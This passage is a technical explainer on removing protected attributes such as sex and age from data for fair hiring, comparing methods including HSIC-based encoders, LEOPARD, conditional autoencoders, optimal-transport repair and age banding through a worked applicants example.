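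In Shao and colleagues' experiments with kSAL, the accuracy of predicting gender from word embeddings fell from 99.9% to 44.5% with a polynomial kernel and from 95.7% to 50.2% with a Gaussian one. The 44.5% is odd, because reversing the classifier's answers would make them right 55.5% of the time. In each case the classifier used the same kernel as the removal, so the results don't show whether a different kind of classifier could still recover gender. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that kSAL removes only the kinds of non-linearity its kernel captures. The method also returns a representation with almost as many numbers per record as there are records, which would mean nearly 1,000 numbers for each applicant.

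### HSIC: measuring dependence on the output

The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) uses kernels to measure how much the encoder's output Z still depends on the attribute S, rather than to remove directions from a fixed feature space. It is based on finding pairs of smooth functions, f of Z and g of S, with high covariance. HSIC is the sum of the squares of all the covariances found by searching for such pairs systematically. With suitable kernels, such as the Gaussian, the sum is zero only if Z and S are independent.

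For n applicants, the usual estimator is

HSIC = (1/n²) × trace(K H L H).

K is an n × n table of the similarities between each pair of applicants' altered records, and L is the same for their protected attributes. H subtracts the row and column averages. The result is high when applicants with similar records also tend to have similar protected attributes. In a finite sample, it is usually slightly above zero even when the records and the attribute are independent.

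For the test scores, let L be 1 for two applicants of the same sex and 0 otherwise, and let K be exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the difference between two scores and the width σ is 10. K is then 1 for two men, 0.607 for a man and a woman, and either 1 or 0.135 for two women. The HSIC is 0.041. If K is instead the product of the two centred scores, which makes the test linear, the HSIC is exactly zero.

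An encoder can lower this measure, too, without removing any information about the protected attribute. Dividing all scores by ten reduces the HSIC from 0.041 to less than 0.00001. Methods that train an encoder on HSIC therefore standardise the size of its output and adjust the kernel width to the typical distance between records.

HSIC takes little computation on a small dataset, since 1,000 applicants give a table of a million similarities. More importantly, HSIC can replace the adversary. It evaluates a large family of functions in one calculation, so there is no second network whose training can fall behind the encoder's. However, the result depends on the kernel. Relations much finer than the kernel's width contribute little to the total, and may not be detectable at all in a sample of limited size.

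### Obliviator: many small steps

Akbari and colleagues' method, Obliviator, alternates between two steps.

In one step, it trains an encoder for some 25 to 30 passes to minimise

HSIC(Z, S) − a × HSIC(Z, X) − b × HSIC(Z, X′) − c × HSIC(Z, Y).

Here X is the original record, X′ is the record at the start of the round, and Y is the outcome of interest, such as a person's profession. a, b and c are the weights on the last three terms. Without data on outcomes, the last term drops out.

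In the other step, Obliviator keeps the encoder fixed and finds functions of Z that covary as strongly as possible with X, X′ and Y but not at all with S. This is an eigenvalue problem with an exact solution. The values of the best functions become the input for the next round.

The second step is there because HSIC is a single total, and an encoder trained to lower one total and raise others tends to lose weak but useful relations first. Re-expressing the data after each round makes those relations more prominent again. In support of this, when Akbari and colleagues trained a single encoder on the same loss, with either one or four hidden layers, the accuracy of predicting gender fell at first but then levelled off above chance.

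They tested the method on three collections of text. Bias in Bios contains short biographies labelled with gender and one of 28 professions. The two DIAL datasets contain tweets labelled by dialect, as in Han and colleagues' experiment, and the task is to predict either the sentiment or whether the tweet mentions another user. For each method, the figure for leakage is the accuracy of the strongest of ten attackers. Obliviator brought it close to chance in every setting. The best of the earlier methods left these gaps above chance, in percentage points:

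| Dataset | Fine-tuned model, outcomes known | Frozen model, outcomes unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DIAL, mentions | 12 | 12 |
| DIAL, sentiment | 13 | 9 |
| Bias in Bios | 14 | 8 |

The competing methods included INLP, kSAL and, for language models that had first been trained further on the task ("fine-tuned"), an adversarial method called AdS. Two others, FaRM and KRaM, spread out the records within each group until the groups are hard to tell apart; KRaM uses a kernel to do this. Each can deal with non-linear relations to some extent, but a good attacker still predicted the protected attribute clearly better than chance.

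Another experiment varied how closely dialect and sentiment were linked. When both dialects had equal shares of happy and sad tweets, lowering the attacker's accuracy to 55% reduced sentiment accuracy only from 75.4% to 74.5%. When 80% of the happy tweets were in African American English and 80% of the sad ones in Standard American English, sentiment accuracy fell from 72.4% to 57.8%.

Akbari and colleagues attribute the drop to a biased estimate of HSIC, but simple arithmetic explains it at least as well. Anyone who can predict sentiment can use the prediction to guess dialect. If sentiment predictions are right with probability a, and errors are equally common in both dialects, the guess is right with probability 0.8a + 0.2(1 − a). To keep that at 55%, any removal method must hold a to 58% or less, provided that the test data have the same mix as the training data.

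Obliviator outputs a representation, which at one stage in the biography experiments consisted of just three numbers per person. There is also no proof that the training reaches the best solution.

### Matching the groups' distributions

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, try to give women's and men's altered records the same distribution, which amounts to independence. Their method, LEOPARD, measures the difference between the two distributions by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Its square is

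MMD² = (average similarity of two women) + (average similarity of two men) − 2 × (average similarity of a woman and a man).

For the test scores, with the same Gaussian kernel as before, MMD² is 0.568 + 1 − 2 × 0.607 = 0.355. With two groups, MMD and HSIC measure the same thing. If p is the share of women and L is defined as above, HSIC equals 2p²(1 − p)² × MMD². Here that is 0.115 × 0.355 = 0.041, the same value as before.

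LEOPARD therefore differs from Obliviator in its encoder, not in its measure of dependence. LEOPARD allows only an orthogonal projection, which keeps r dimensions of the representation and drops the rest. This projection can't lower the measured dependence just by scaling down the data, and it preserves distances within the dimensions it keeps. The user decides how much to remove by setting r.

A projection chosen with a non-linear measure is still a linear map, so with the test scores it can only keep the column or delete it.

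Saillenfest and Lemberger found that the method had trouble with strong linear signals, because MMD puts no special weight on equal averages. It worked better after a variant of LEACE had removed those signals. These are the accuracies on Bias in Bios, where always naming the largest group gives 53.5% for gender and 33.5% for profession:

| Method | Gender | Profession |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No removal | 99.4% | 80.0% |
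| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| LEACE, then LEOPARD with 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEACE, then LEOPARD with 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% |

With 150 dimensions, LEOPARD hid gender slightly better than KRaM and preserved far more about profession. On tweets, it did worse than FaRM and KRaM at both hiding dialect and preserving sentiment. FaRM and KRaM lowered the accuracy for dialect to 53.7% and kept the accuracy for sentiment at 73.9%, while LEOPARD with LEACE, at 15 dimensions, left them at 57.2% and 70.2%. Saillenfest and Lemberger put this down to the linear map, which has to drop many dimensions when the protected attribute is encoded non-linearly.

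In this study, attackers can predict gender only 3 points above chance after KRaM is applied. Akbari and colleagues found that no earlier method got within 8 points of chance on the same biographies with a frozen model. Much of the difference is probably due to the attackers. Saillenfest and Lemberger used small neural networks from a standard software library, while Akbari and colleagues took the best result from several kinds of attacker.

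LEOPARD is also one of the few methods here tested on more than two groups. On word embeddings labelled male, female or neutral, it reduced an attacker's accuracy from 100% to 36.3%, where random guessing would give 33.3%. It needs groups, so it cannot treat age as a number.

### Rebuilding the record from Z and the attribute

An autoencoder that has to hide sex faces a conflict. The decoder can rebuild the record more accurately if Z reveals sex, so the reconstruction loss rewards the leakage that the other part of the loss punishes. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, remove much of this conflict by giving the decoder the protected attribute as a second input. The loss becomes

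L = average of ‖x − d(z, s)‖² + λ × HSIC(Z, S),

where d is the decoder. Z no longer has to carry sex, because the decoder gets it anyway. There is no adversary, and the encoder and decoder train together on one loss.

Suppose instead that half of the men score 45 on the test and half 55, while half of the women score 40 and half 60. The averages are still equal, and the distance from 50 still reveals sex. The encoder can set Z to "low" for scores of 40 and 45 and to "high" for scores of 55 and 60. Half of each sex is then "low", so Z is independent of sex. The decoder can still rebuild every score exactly from Z and sex.

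Simai and colleagues prove that such a solution is the best possible. For any Z that an encoder computes from X and that is independent of S, the information Z holds about X is

I(X; Z) = H(X | S) − H(X | Z, S).

The first term is the uncertainty about the record when only sex is known, and no encoder can change it. The second is the uncertainty that remains when Z is known as well. If the decoder rebuilds every record perfectly, the second term is zero, so no other independent Z can hold more information. In the example, Z holds one bit, which distinguishes the lower score from the higher one.

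The theorem describes the ideal solution but does not show that training will find it, or even that it exists. To show that it exists, Simai and colleagues assume that each record is a function of the attribute and a hidden remainder U, that U is independent of the attribute, and that different combinations of the two always produce different records. The last condition is a strong one because it implies that the original record reveals the attribute exactly.

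The original version of the test scores does reveal sex exactly, but it breaks the assumptions in another way. All men have the same score, so any fixed encoder gives them all the same Z. Independence then requires every woman to have that Z too, which removes all the information in the column. Only a random encoder could do better. It could give each man 40 or 60 by coin toss, which would keep the women's scores and make the column independent of sex, but an employer would struggle to justify the random scores to the men.

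To see what happens when U and the attribute are related, Simai and colleagues built artificial data with a four-valued attribute and three hidden numbers, then tied one of the numbers more and more closely to the attribute. The attacker's accuracy stayed near chance (25%) throughout. As desired, the representation gradually lost the tied number and kept the other two almost intact. However, the artificial records always revealed the attribute exactly, so the experiment did not test the strongest condition.

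On Bias in Bios the method clearly beat Obliviator. The table gives the accuracy for profession at about the same accuracy for gender, where chance is 53.7%:

| Language model | Gender | Profession, conditional autoencoder | Profession, Obliviator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56% or 61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| LLaMA | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

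For BERT, Obliviator reached 56% without using the professions during removal and 61% when it used them. The autoencoder never used them. The LLaMA row is weaker evidence about full removal, because 63% is well above chance. The study reports the best of five training runs for every method, so someone who trains only once can expect somewhat worse results.

A direct test for dependence, run on the tweets, gave less favourable results. Simai and colleagues computed the HSIC on new data and compared it with the values after shuffling the attribute. With samples of 1,000 tweets, the test never detected dependence in 20 attempts. With 5,000, it detected dependence in 13 of 20 attempts on one dataset and 10 of 20 on the other. Some information about dialect therefore remained, but too little for the test to detect in a sample the size of the applicants table.

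The output is a representation of 512 numbers. The decoder could turn it into an altered dataset, but only if it receives the same value of the attribute for everybody. In the variation with four scores, decoding all applicants as women gives each of them a score of 40 or 60. These scores depend only on Z, so they are as independent of sex as Z is. Decoding each applicant with their own sex would restore both the original scores and the leak.

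### From text to tables

All the comparisons between these non-linear methods use representations of words or texts, mostly with a two-valued attribute. None uses a table like Adult, let alone one with 1,000 rows and four columns. There are several reasons to expect worse results on such a table.

The biographies are close to the ideal case of the autoencoder's theorem, since an attacker can predict gender from the original representation with 99.4% accuracy. In the applicants table, a nurse may be a woman or a man, so occupation does not determine sex and the theorem's assumptions fail. An encoder that makes its output independent of sex may then have to discard other information about the applicants too.

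An encoder also has fewer ways to change a table than a text representation, which consists of hundreds or thousands of continuous numbers. The occupation column in the earlier example has only three values, and merging all three was the only way to make it exactly independent of sex. The encoder has more options for a column with many distinct values, such as an unrounded test score.

Another difficulty with kernels is that they rely on distances between records. If the test score runs from 0 to 100 while occupation is coded as zeros and ones, two applicants who differ by 20 points are far apart, and a nurse and an engineer with equal scores are almost identical. HSIC would then barely detect the relation between occupation and the protected attribute. Putting the columns on comparable scales helps, but someone has to decide how many points on the test count as much as a change of occupation.

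Finally, Bias in Bios has nearly 400,000 biographies, while the employer has only 1,000 applicants. Similarities are easy to compute exactly for 1,000 applicants, but a network with a 512-number output could fit peculiarities of the sample, and the tests on tweets suggest that the employer could not detect moderate leakage. A small conditional autoencoder with an HSIC penalty is a sensible choice for a table of this size. Once the HSIC is low on the training data, the employer should start testing for leakage, because a low value there does not prove independence.

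## When columns reveal the attribute only in combination

Suppose the applicants table has 500 women and 500 men, and each combination of postcode zone and occupation has 250 applicants:

| Zone and occupation | Women | Men |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Northern nurses | 200 | 50 |
| Northern drivers | 50 | 200 |
| Southern nurses | 50 | 200 |
| Southern drivers | 200 | 50 |

Half of the nurses are women, and so are half of the drivers, half of the northerners and half of the southerners. Zone alone or occupation alone therefore predicts sex no better than a coin toss. Using both columns, we can guess "woman" for northern nurses and southern drivers and "man" for everyone else, and be right 80% of the time.

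Both columns have zero covariance with sex, so LEACE and similar linear methods leave this table unchanged. HSIC detects the interaction only if the employer computes it on whole records.

### Repairing one column at a time

Feldman and colleagues propose a repair that returns an altered dataset. For a numeric column it has three steps:

1. Rank each applicant's value among applicants of the same sex.
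2. At each rank, take the median of the groups' values. With two groups, this is the point halfway between the woman's value and the man's.
3. Give that value to everyone at that rank.

They illustrate this with invented exam scores, which average 550 for women and 400 for men, with standard deviations of 100 and 50. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's average, so the repair gives both 625. Afterwards, the two sexes have the same distribution of scores, and everyone keeps their rank within their own sex.

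The procedure leaves every applicant's postcode zone unchanged. With north coded as 0 and south as 1, the lower half of the ranks has the value 0 and the upper half has the value 1 among both women and men, so the halfway value at each rank is the one both groups already have. The same happens with occupation. The repaired table is therefore identical to the original and still reveals sex 80% of the time.

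The same problem can arise with columns that have more than two values, because the repair leaves any column unchanged if women and men have the same distribution in it. Feldman and colleagues prove that nobody can predict the attribute after the repair, but they prove this only for a single column. When there are several, they repair each one separately. Johndrow and Lum point out that this makes each column independent of the attribute but does not make the whole record independent of it.

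Feldman and colleagues' experiments could hardly have revealed the problem, because their three classifiers (logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and Gaussian naive Bayes) each add up a separate contribution from every column and so cannot represent an interaction. Feldman and colleagues also dropped all columns with unordered categories, such as occupation. The experiments do show that the repair reduces accuracy much more on some datasets than on others. On Adult, the balanced accuracy of predicting income (1 − BER) fell only from about 74% to 72%, but on the German credit data the accuracy of predicting creditworthiness fell from about 72% to 50%, which is no better than guessing.

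### The smallest change that removes the interaction

How many rows would a joint repair have to change? The answer depends on the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the two groups' shares in each cell. Of the women, 40% are northern nurses, 10% northern drivers, 10% southern nurses and 40% southern drivers. For the men, the shares are 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%. Each of the four differences is 0.3, so the distance is 0.6. Del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues (2018), in *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory*, prove that the lowest possible balanced error rate is

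½ × (1 − total variation distance),

which is 0.2 here, in line with the 80% of correct guesses.

Moving one applicant to another cell reduces the distance by at most 1/500, so bringing it to zero takes at least 300 moves. The following 300 moves are enough. In the north, 75 female nurses become drivers and 75 male drivers become nurses. In the south, 75 female drivers become nurses and 75 male nurses become drivers. Each cell then has 125 women and 125 men.

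The employer could instead keep the occupations and change the recorded zones, switching 75 female nurses and 75 male drivers from north to south, and 75 male nurses and 75 female drivers from south to north. This also takes 300 changes and works just as well. The data give no reason to prefer either repair, so the employer has to decide which column matters more. For a nursing job, 300 wrong occupations would do far more damage than 300 wrong zones.

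Both repairs require knowing each applicant's sex, since they treat female and male northern nurses differently. An encoder that sees only zone and occupation cannot make either repair. For every northern nurse it leaves in place, it must move in another applicant from a cell where the other sex is the majority, and the same holds for the other three cells. It must therefore change at least half of the rows, or 500. It can reach this minimum by giving everyone the same occupation or everyone the same zone.

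An employer who only wants to correct one existing model has even more choice. *On the Direction of Discrimination* (Wang, Ustun and Calmon, 2018) describes two ways to do this. The first changes the mix of records in one group until the model's outputs match those for the other group, and the second also makes the records themselves match. Only the second would protect a dataset that others will use for new models. The method returns a function showing which kinds of record should become rarer or more common, rather than a dataset or a model. Computing this function requires one model that predicts the outcome and another that predicts the protected attribute from all the columns. In the paper's test on COMPAS, both were logistic regressions. In the table above, a logistic regression gives every applicant a 50% probability of being a woman, so the part of the correction that makes the records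 match would be zero.

### Repairing the columns in a chain

Johndrow and Lum's method returns an altered dataset and can handle interactions. It repairs the first column given the protected attribute, the second given the attribute and the repaired first column, and so on. At each step, it ranks an applicant's value among applicants of the same sex who have the same repaired values in the earlier columns. It then replaces that value with the value at the same rank among all applicants.

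When a column has few values, many applicants share a rank, so the method has to break ties at random. Suppose the employer starts with the zone, which stays unchanged, and then moves to occupation, ranking nurses below drivers. Among northern women, 80% are nurses, so each nurse gets a random rank between 0 and 0.8. Half of all applicants in the table are nurses, so those with a rank below 0.5 remain nurses and the others become drivers. On average, 75 of the 200 nurses among northern women switch. Among northern men, drivers get ranks between 0.2 and 1, and on average 75 of the 200 drivers become nurses. With the corresponding changes in the south, the method alters 300 rows on average, the smallest number possible.

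If the employer had started with occupation, the method would have left the occupations alone and changed 300 zones. Johndrow and Lum call the order arbitrary. It doesn't affect independence, but it does determine which column is changed. For their own data, they put the columns with the most complicated distributions first, because those are easier to model before many other columns are involved. An employer might prefer to start with the columns that matter most for the job.

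The method also removes more than it needs to, because it makes each repaired column independent of the earlier repaired columns as well as of sex. If engineers score higher than clerks on the test, for example, that relation disappears from the repaired table, even if it is the same for women and men. To keep it, the method could replace each value with the one that has the same rank among applicants of both sexes with the same earlier repaired values, instead of among all applicants.

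Johndrow and Lum tested the method on 10,000 simulated records with an interaction, in which a count rose much more steeply with another column in one group than in the other. Repairing each column separately still left a model's predictions for the group with the steeper rise with a much longer tail of high values. After the chained repair, the two groups' predictions had nearly the same distribution. The test favored the method, because the repair used the same families of distributions that had generated the data.

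They also removed race from six columns of the COMPAS data. A random forest then predicted re-arrest with an AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.72 before the removal, and its predictions had nearly the same distribution for each race. Because the removal is partly random, they repeated it 50 times and averaged the predictions so that no one's risk score would depend on a single draw.

The repair depends on the model for each column. If the employer predicts occupation from sex and zone with an ordinary logistic regression that has no interaction term, the regression predicts 50% for everyone and the repair changes nothing. Johndrow and Lum warn about missing interaction terms and advise against automating the procedure. But one of their checks measures the association between only two columns at a time. In the table above, every such association is already zero, so the data would pass that check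 without any repair.

More data would let the employer rely less on such models, but the amount needed grows quickly with the number of columns. Ten two-valued columns have 1,024 combinations, more than the number of applicants. The employer must therefore assume that most interactions do not exist, even though it does not know whether they do.

### Matching women with men

Optimal transport turns one distribution into another while moving the data as little as possible. Del Barrio and colleagues use it to repair all the numeric columns of a dataset at once. They compute the squared distance between every woman's record and every man's, and find the matching with the lowest total distance. They then replace the two records in each match with a weighted average.

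In the table with 500 women and 500 men, each woman is paired with one man. In 200 pairs, both partners are in the same cell, so nothing changes. In the other 300, they differ in one column and both take the average of their two values, which can make an applicant half nurse and half driver. For categories, an alternative is to toss a coin and copy one partner's record to the other. This changes 300 rows and creates no impossible occupations.

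More than one matching can have the smallest total distance. For example, a female northern nurse is equally close to a male northern driver and a male southern nurse. Del Barrio and colleagues cite a theorem that guarantees a single best solution, but it requires smoothly spread distributions, which categorical columns don't have.

Matching is also harder when the groups differ in size. With 400 women and 600 men, each woman has to be matched with one and a half men. Del Barrio and colleagues split such a record into several copies with different weights, so the altered dataset has more rows than the original. Averaging the copies restores one row per person, but the two groups no longer match exactly.

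They compared both versions with column-by-column repair on five numeric columns of Adult. The ratio in this table is the share of women for whom the model predicts a high income, divided by the share of men:

| Repair | Error, logistic regression | Ratio | Error, random forest | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20.6% | 0.50 | 16.8% | 0.48 |
| Column by column | 21.3% | 0.94 | 21.5% | 1.09 |
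| Joint, averaged | 21.8% | 0.94 | 22.7% | 1.10 |
| Joint, weighted copies | 20.8% | 1.00 | 20.5% | 1.00 |

The version with weighted copies is the best of the three, but the differences are small. The ratios have margins of error of about 0.1, and repairing the columns separately had already removed most of the gap. Any strong interactions between these five columns hardly affected the decisions. The perfect ratios were guaranteed because the researchers repaired the test records using each person's sex, which made the women's and men's records identical. Any model would have had a ratio of 1 on them.

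#### Partial repairs

Feldman and colleagues suggest moving the values only part of the way, to preserve more of the data. Del Barrio and colleagues show that this can fail badly. Suppose the men's test scores are spread evenly between 40 and 50 and the women's between 60 and 70. A full repair would place everyone between 50 and 60. A half repair places the men between 45 and 55 and the women between 55 and 65. The groups don't overlap, so the score still reveals everyone's sex.

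As an alternative, they propose fully repairing a random selection of the records and leaving the others unchanged. If half of the records are repaired, the total variation distance is at most 0.5, so no one can predict sex with a balanced error rate below 0.25. On Adult with logistic regression, repairing 30% of the records brought the ratio safely above 0.8, while the other method had to move the values 55% of the way. With a random forest, both methods needed 50%.

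#### New applicants and small groups

A matching covers only the people in the table, so the employer has no partner for someone who applies next month. *A proposal of smooth interpolation to optimal transport for restoring biased data* (2025) addresses this by interpolating between the known matches. The employer would also need to know the new applicant's sex, as with the column-by-column and chained repairs. An encoder that takes only the ordinary columns does not need this information.

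Langbridge, Quinn and Shorten (2024), in *Overcoming Representation Bias in Fairness-Aware data Repair using Optimal Transport*, also want a repair that works on new records. They learn a separate repair for each subgroup defined by the protected attribute and an ordinary one, such as sex and occupation. In the table above, repairing the zone within each occupation would remove the interaction. But the number of subgroups grows exponentially with the number of attributes that define them, and a repair learned from a small subgroup is poor. Langbridge and colleagues therefore keep collecting records for each subgroup until new ones hardly change its estimated distribution, which an employer with a fixed table of 1,000 applicants cannot do.

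More columns also make matching harder. Two applicants may have similar test scores and graduation years, but they are less likely to also be similar on twenty other columns. The average distance between partners therefore tends to grow, and so does the damage to the data.

### An adversary that reads the whole record

Čevora's adversary receives the complete altered record, so the employer does not have to list the possible interactions in advance. However, his experiments do not test for interactions separately, and his attackers are built like the adversary, so they may have missed the same interactions it did.

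The adversary needs a hidden layer. If north and nurse are coded as 1, and south and driver as 0, applicants whose two numbers add up to 0 or 2 are mostly women, and those with a sum of 1 are mostly men. A network with a hidden layer can add the two columns and treat a sum of 1 differently from 0 and 2. This pattern is called a parity because it depends on whether the number of ones is even or odd. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) shows that k + 1 hidden units are enough for a parity of k columns.

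Training may never find the right weights, even when the network is large enough to represent the rule. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) generated records with d random two-valued columns. They picked a random subset of the columns and trained a network to predict whether the number of ones in it was odd or even. The rule had no exceptions, and the hidden layer, with 10 × d units, was wide enough to represent it. The network's accuracy after a fixed number of training steps fell as the number of columns grew, and at around 30 columns it did no better than guessing.

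#### Why the gradient contains so little information

Let p(x) be the network's prediction for record x, and h(x) the correct answer, written as 1 or −1. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient is

average of p(x) × ∇p(x) − average of h(x) × ∇p(x),

where ∇p(x) shows how the prediction changes with each weight. Only the second term depends on which columns matter. It measures the correlation between the correct answer and ∇p(x).

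There are 2^d possible subsets, each with its own parity, and any two of these parities are uncorrelated. A single function cannot correlate strongly with many functions that are uncorrelated with one another. Its squared correlations with all of them add up to no more than its own average square. Averaged over the possible subsets, the squared size of the second term is therefore at most

G² / 2^d,

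where G² bounds the average squared length of ∇p(x). For 30 columns, 2^d is about a billion. The useful part of the gradient is then typically about 0.00003 × G, while the random error from having only 1,000 applicants is around 0.03 × G, a thousand times larger. The bound holds for any network, so adding layers doesn't help.

The data may contain all the information needed to find the relevant columns. If there are no exceptions, each record gives an equation, and a computer can solve these equations with little more than d records. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses parities to illustrate this difference between methods that work with averages and methods that use the exact records. But the exact method fails when there are exceptions, and 20% of the records in the applicants table are exceptions.

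The result does not rule out neural networks learning parities. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) notes that a suitable algorithm can reconstruct a parity from the gradients on individual records. The bound also averages over all subsets, so a particular one could still be easy to learn. For networks with one hidden layer and a common way of choosing the starting weights, Shoshani and Shamir prove that training fails on any fixed parity unless the number of steps grows exponentially with the number of columns in it. For a run of 1,000 steps, however, their guarantee applies only to parities of more than 120 columns, and few employers need to consider parities that large.

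#### Interactions between a few columns

Interactions between two or three columns are more plausible, and networks can learn them. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained many kinds of network on parities of two to four columns out of 10, 20 or 30. With a suitable step size, each kind learned the parity within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the attempts. The number of steps needed rose steeply as the parity included more columns.

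For most networks, the error stayed near chance for a long time and then suddenly dropped. The weights were improving throughout, but this wasn't visible in the loss or the error. An adversary at chance level may therefore not have reached the drop yet. Until it does, the encoder gets hardly any signal about the interaction, and its changes to the data may disrupt the adversary's slow progress. This makes it even more important to train the adversary for long stretches with the encoder frozen.

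Barak and colleagues mostly gave their networks new random records at every step, whereas the employer has only 1,000 records. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) summarises theoretical results showing that methods that rely on averages need on the order of d^(k−1) records to learn a parity of k out of d columns. With 30 columns, that is 30 records for a pair, 900 for three columns and 27,000 for four. These figures leave out constant factors, so they show only how fast the requirement grows.

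Real tables are usually easier than this, because an interaction tends to leave traces in single columns. If there were 350 northern nurses and only 150 northern drivers, with the same shares of women as before, 62% of northerners would be women. The zone alone would then give an adversary a clue to start from. Barak and colleagues cite several studies in which networks learned parities efficiently from such uneven data. But if the adversary finds these single-column traces first, the encoder may learn to remove them, which leaves data closer to the hard case.

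### Decision trees and direct counts

Decision trees are an alternative for tables, since they split the records by one column after another and so can represent any interaction. But the training algorithm usually chooses each split for its immediate benefit. In the applicants table, splitting by zone or occupation alone leaves 50% women on both sides, so an algorithm that requires every split to improve the prediction makes no splits at all. If it continues splitting anyway, the tree will separate all four cells and predict sex with 80% accuracy.

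With 30 columns, the splitting rule of such a tree doesn't favour the right two at the start. But if the tree happens to split by zone, occupation becomes very informative at the next step. A random forest has many chances to make such a split, so it should be good at finding pairs. For a parity of three columns, it needs two lucky splits in a row, and each split leaves fewer records for the next. In the experiments by Johndrow and Lum and by del Barrio and colleagues, random forests predicted re-arrest and income, not the protected attribute, so the results don't show how well forests work as attackers.

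In a small table, the employer can count the women in each combination of values. Four columns form only six pairs and four groups of three. In a cell of 250 applicants, the share of women typically varies by about 3 percentage points by chance, so a share of 80% is easy to spot. Counting works less well when a column has many values. A hundred postcode zones and three occupations make 300 cells of about three applicants each. Having many columns also makes it harder. With 30 columns, there are 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, and some will look suspicious by chance. The employer should therefore check any pattern on applicants not used in the search.

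## Dividing age into bands, and what the bands hide

Most of the methods described so far need a protected attribute with few values. Age has dozens, so researchers usually start by dividing it into bands, such as "under 40" and "40 and over", and treating the band as a category. The adversary then predicts the band, and the methods that work for sex also work here. Ceccon and colleagues split the German credit data at age 25, so their result shows how well the other columns separate people on either side of that age, but not whether they separate 30-year-olds from 60-year-olds.

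### A cut in the wrong place

Take a version of the applicants table with 250 people at each of four ages, and count how many live in the northern postcode zone:

| Age | Northerners | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 150 | 60% |
| 35 | 50 | 20% |
| 45 | 50 | 20% |
| 55 | 150 | 60% |

If the employer divides this table at age 40, each band has 500 applicants, of whom 200 (40%) are northerners, so the zone appears unrelated to age. An adversary predicting the band from the zone can do no better than a coin toss, and training gives the encoder no signal to change anything. With four bands, the shares clearly differ. The adversary's lowest possible loss is then 1.300 with the zone and 1.386 without it, so the encoder has some leakage to remove.

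A shortlist of all the northerners would include 60% of the 25- and 55-year-olds but only 20% of the others. It would still satisfy demographic parity between the two bands, because the share selected in a band is an average over the ages in it:

P(selected | band) = Σ P(selected | age a) × P(age a | band).

Individual ages can differ even when their averages are equal. Records that are independent of exact age are also independent of any age band, but records that are independent of one particular set of bands may still depend on exact age.

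A repair based on bands can also introduce new distortions. Suppose everyone in this table graduated at 22, so years since degree is 3, 13, 23 or 33. Feldman and colleagues' repair ranks applicants within each band and gives those at the same rank the value halfway between theirs. With a cut at 40, the 25-year-olds (3) have the same rank as the 45-year-olds (23), so both get 13. The 35- and 55-year-olds both get 23. Nobody can tell from this column which band an applicant belongs to. But the 45-year-olds now appear to have less experience than the 35-year-olds, and a rule that requires 20 years of experience would select only the 35- and 55-year-olds, and all of them.

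The results are stranger near the cut. If ages ran evenly from 22 to 58, an applicant just under 40 would rank highest in the younger band and end up with about 27 years since degree, while an applicant just over 40 would rank lowest in the older band and end up with about 9.

Giving each of the four ages its own band avoids this, but everyone then gets the same value, 18. The column revealed age exactly, so making it independent of age removes all its information.

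### Few bands or many

More bands hide less, but each contains fewer people. This table shows how far the share of northerners in a band would typically stray from 40% by chance, if zone and age were unrelated and the bands were equally large:

| Bands | Applicants per band | Typical chance error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 500 | 2 points |
| 4 | 250 | 3 points |
| 8 | 125 | 4 points |
| 44 (each year from 22 to 65) | about 23 | 10 points |

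With one band per year, the highest and lowest of the 44 shares would usually differ by more than 40 points by chance alone, as much as the real gap in the example. An adversary would have the same problem, because it would have only about 23 examples of each of the 44 categories to learn from. Four to eight bands seem reasonable for a table of 1,000 rows, although important differences may still fall within a band.

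### Losing the order

Bands also discard the order of ages. A cut at 40 separates a 39-year-old from a 40-year-old but groups the 40-year-old with a 64-year-old. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for categories, ignores how far apart two bands are. If the adversary gives a 25-year-old applicant's true band a probability of 10%, its loss is the same whether it puts the other 90% on the next band up, which is nearly right, or on the oldest band, which is badly wrong.

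In *Fair Bubble Sort*, Ferrara, Miyauchi and colleagues (2026) object that the thresholds between bands are arbitrary, and that bands discard both the differences within a band and the order of the bands. Their method needs no bands. It reorders a ranking, such as a list of applicants sorted by score, and leaves the dataset unchanged. They call a ranking fair if the older person is ranked higher in about half of all pairs of people with different ages. If a ranking is unfair, the method swaps neighbours in the ranking until it is fair. They prove that no other fair ranking is closer to the original, provided every change of order counts equally. On four real datasets, their method gave a better balance of fairness and accuracy than methods that use bands.

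The criticism is sound, but their measure misses the gap in the example just as the cut at 40 does. A ranking could place all 400 northerners above all 600 southerners, in random order within each zone. Among the pairs of one northerner and one southerner, the northerner is older in 95,000 and younger in 95,000, so the measure counts this ranking as almost perfectly fair. Yet 60% of the youngest and oldest applicants get one of the top 400 places, compared with 20% of those in between. The measure detects a steady advantage for the young or the old, but an advantage for both over the middle cancels out. A measure therefore has to keep the order of ages and also detect relations that rise and fall, as maximal correlation does.

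### Choosing the cuts from the data

An employer who needs bands, for a report or for a method that accepts only categories, can at least choose the cuts with care. Shilova, Malherbe and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables*, choose the bands that differ most in the outcome of interest. Their method, FairGroups, maximises

Σ P(band k) × [P(outcome | band k) − P(outcome)]²,

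where the sum runs over the bands. This is the variance of the outcome rate between bands, weighted by their size. With living in the north as the outcome, the example gives:

| Bands | Shares of northerners | Criterion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 40; 40 and over | 40%, 40% | 0 |
| Under 30; 30 and over | 60%, 33% | 0.013 |
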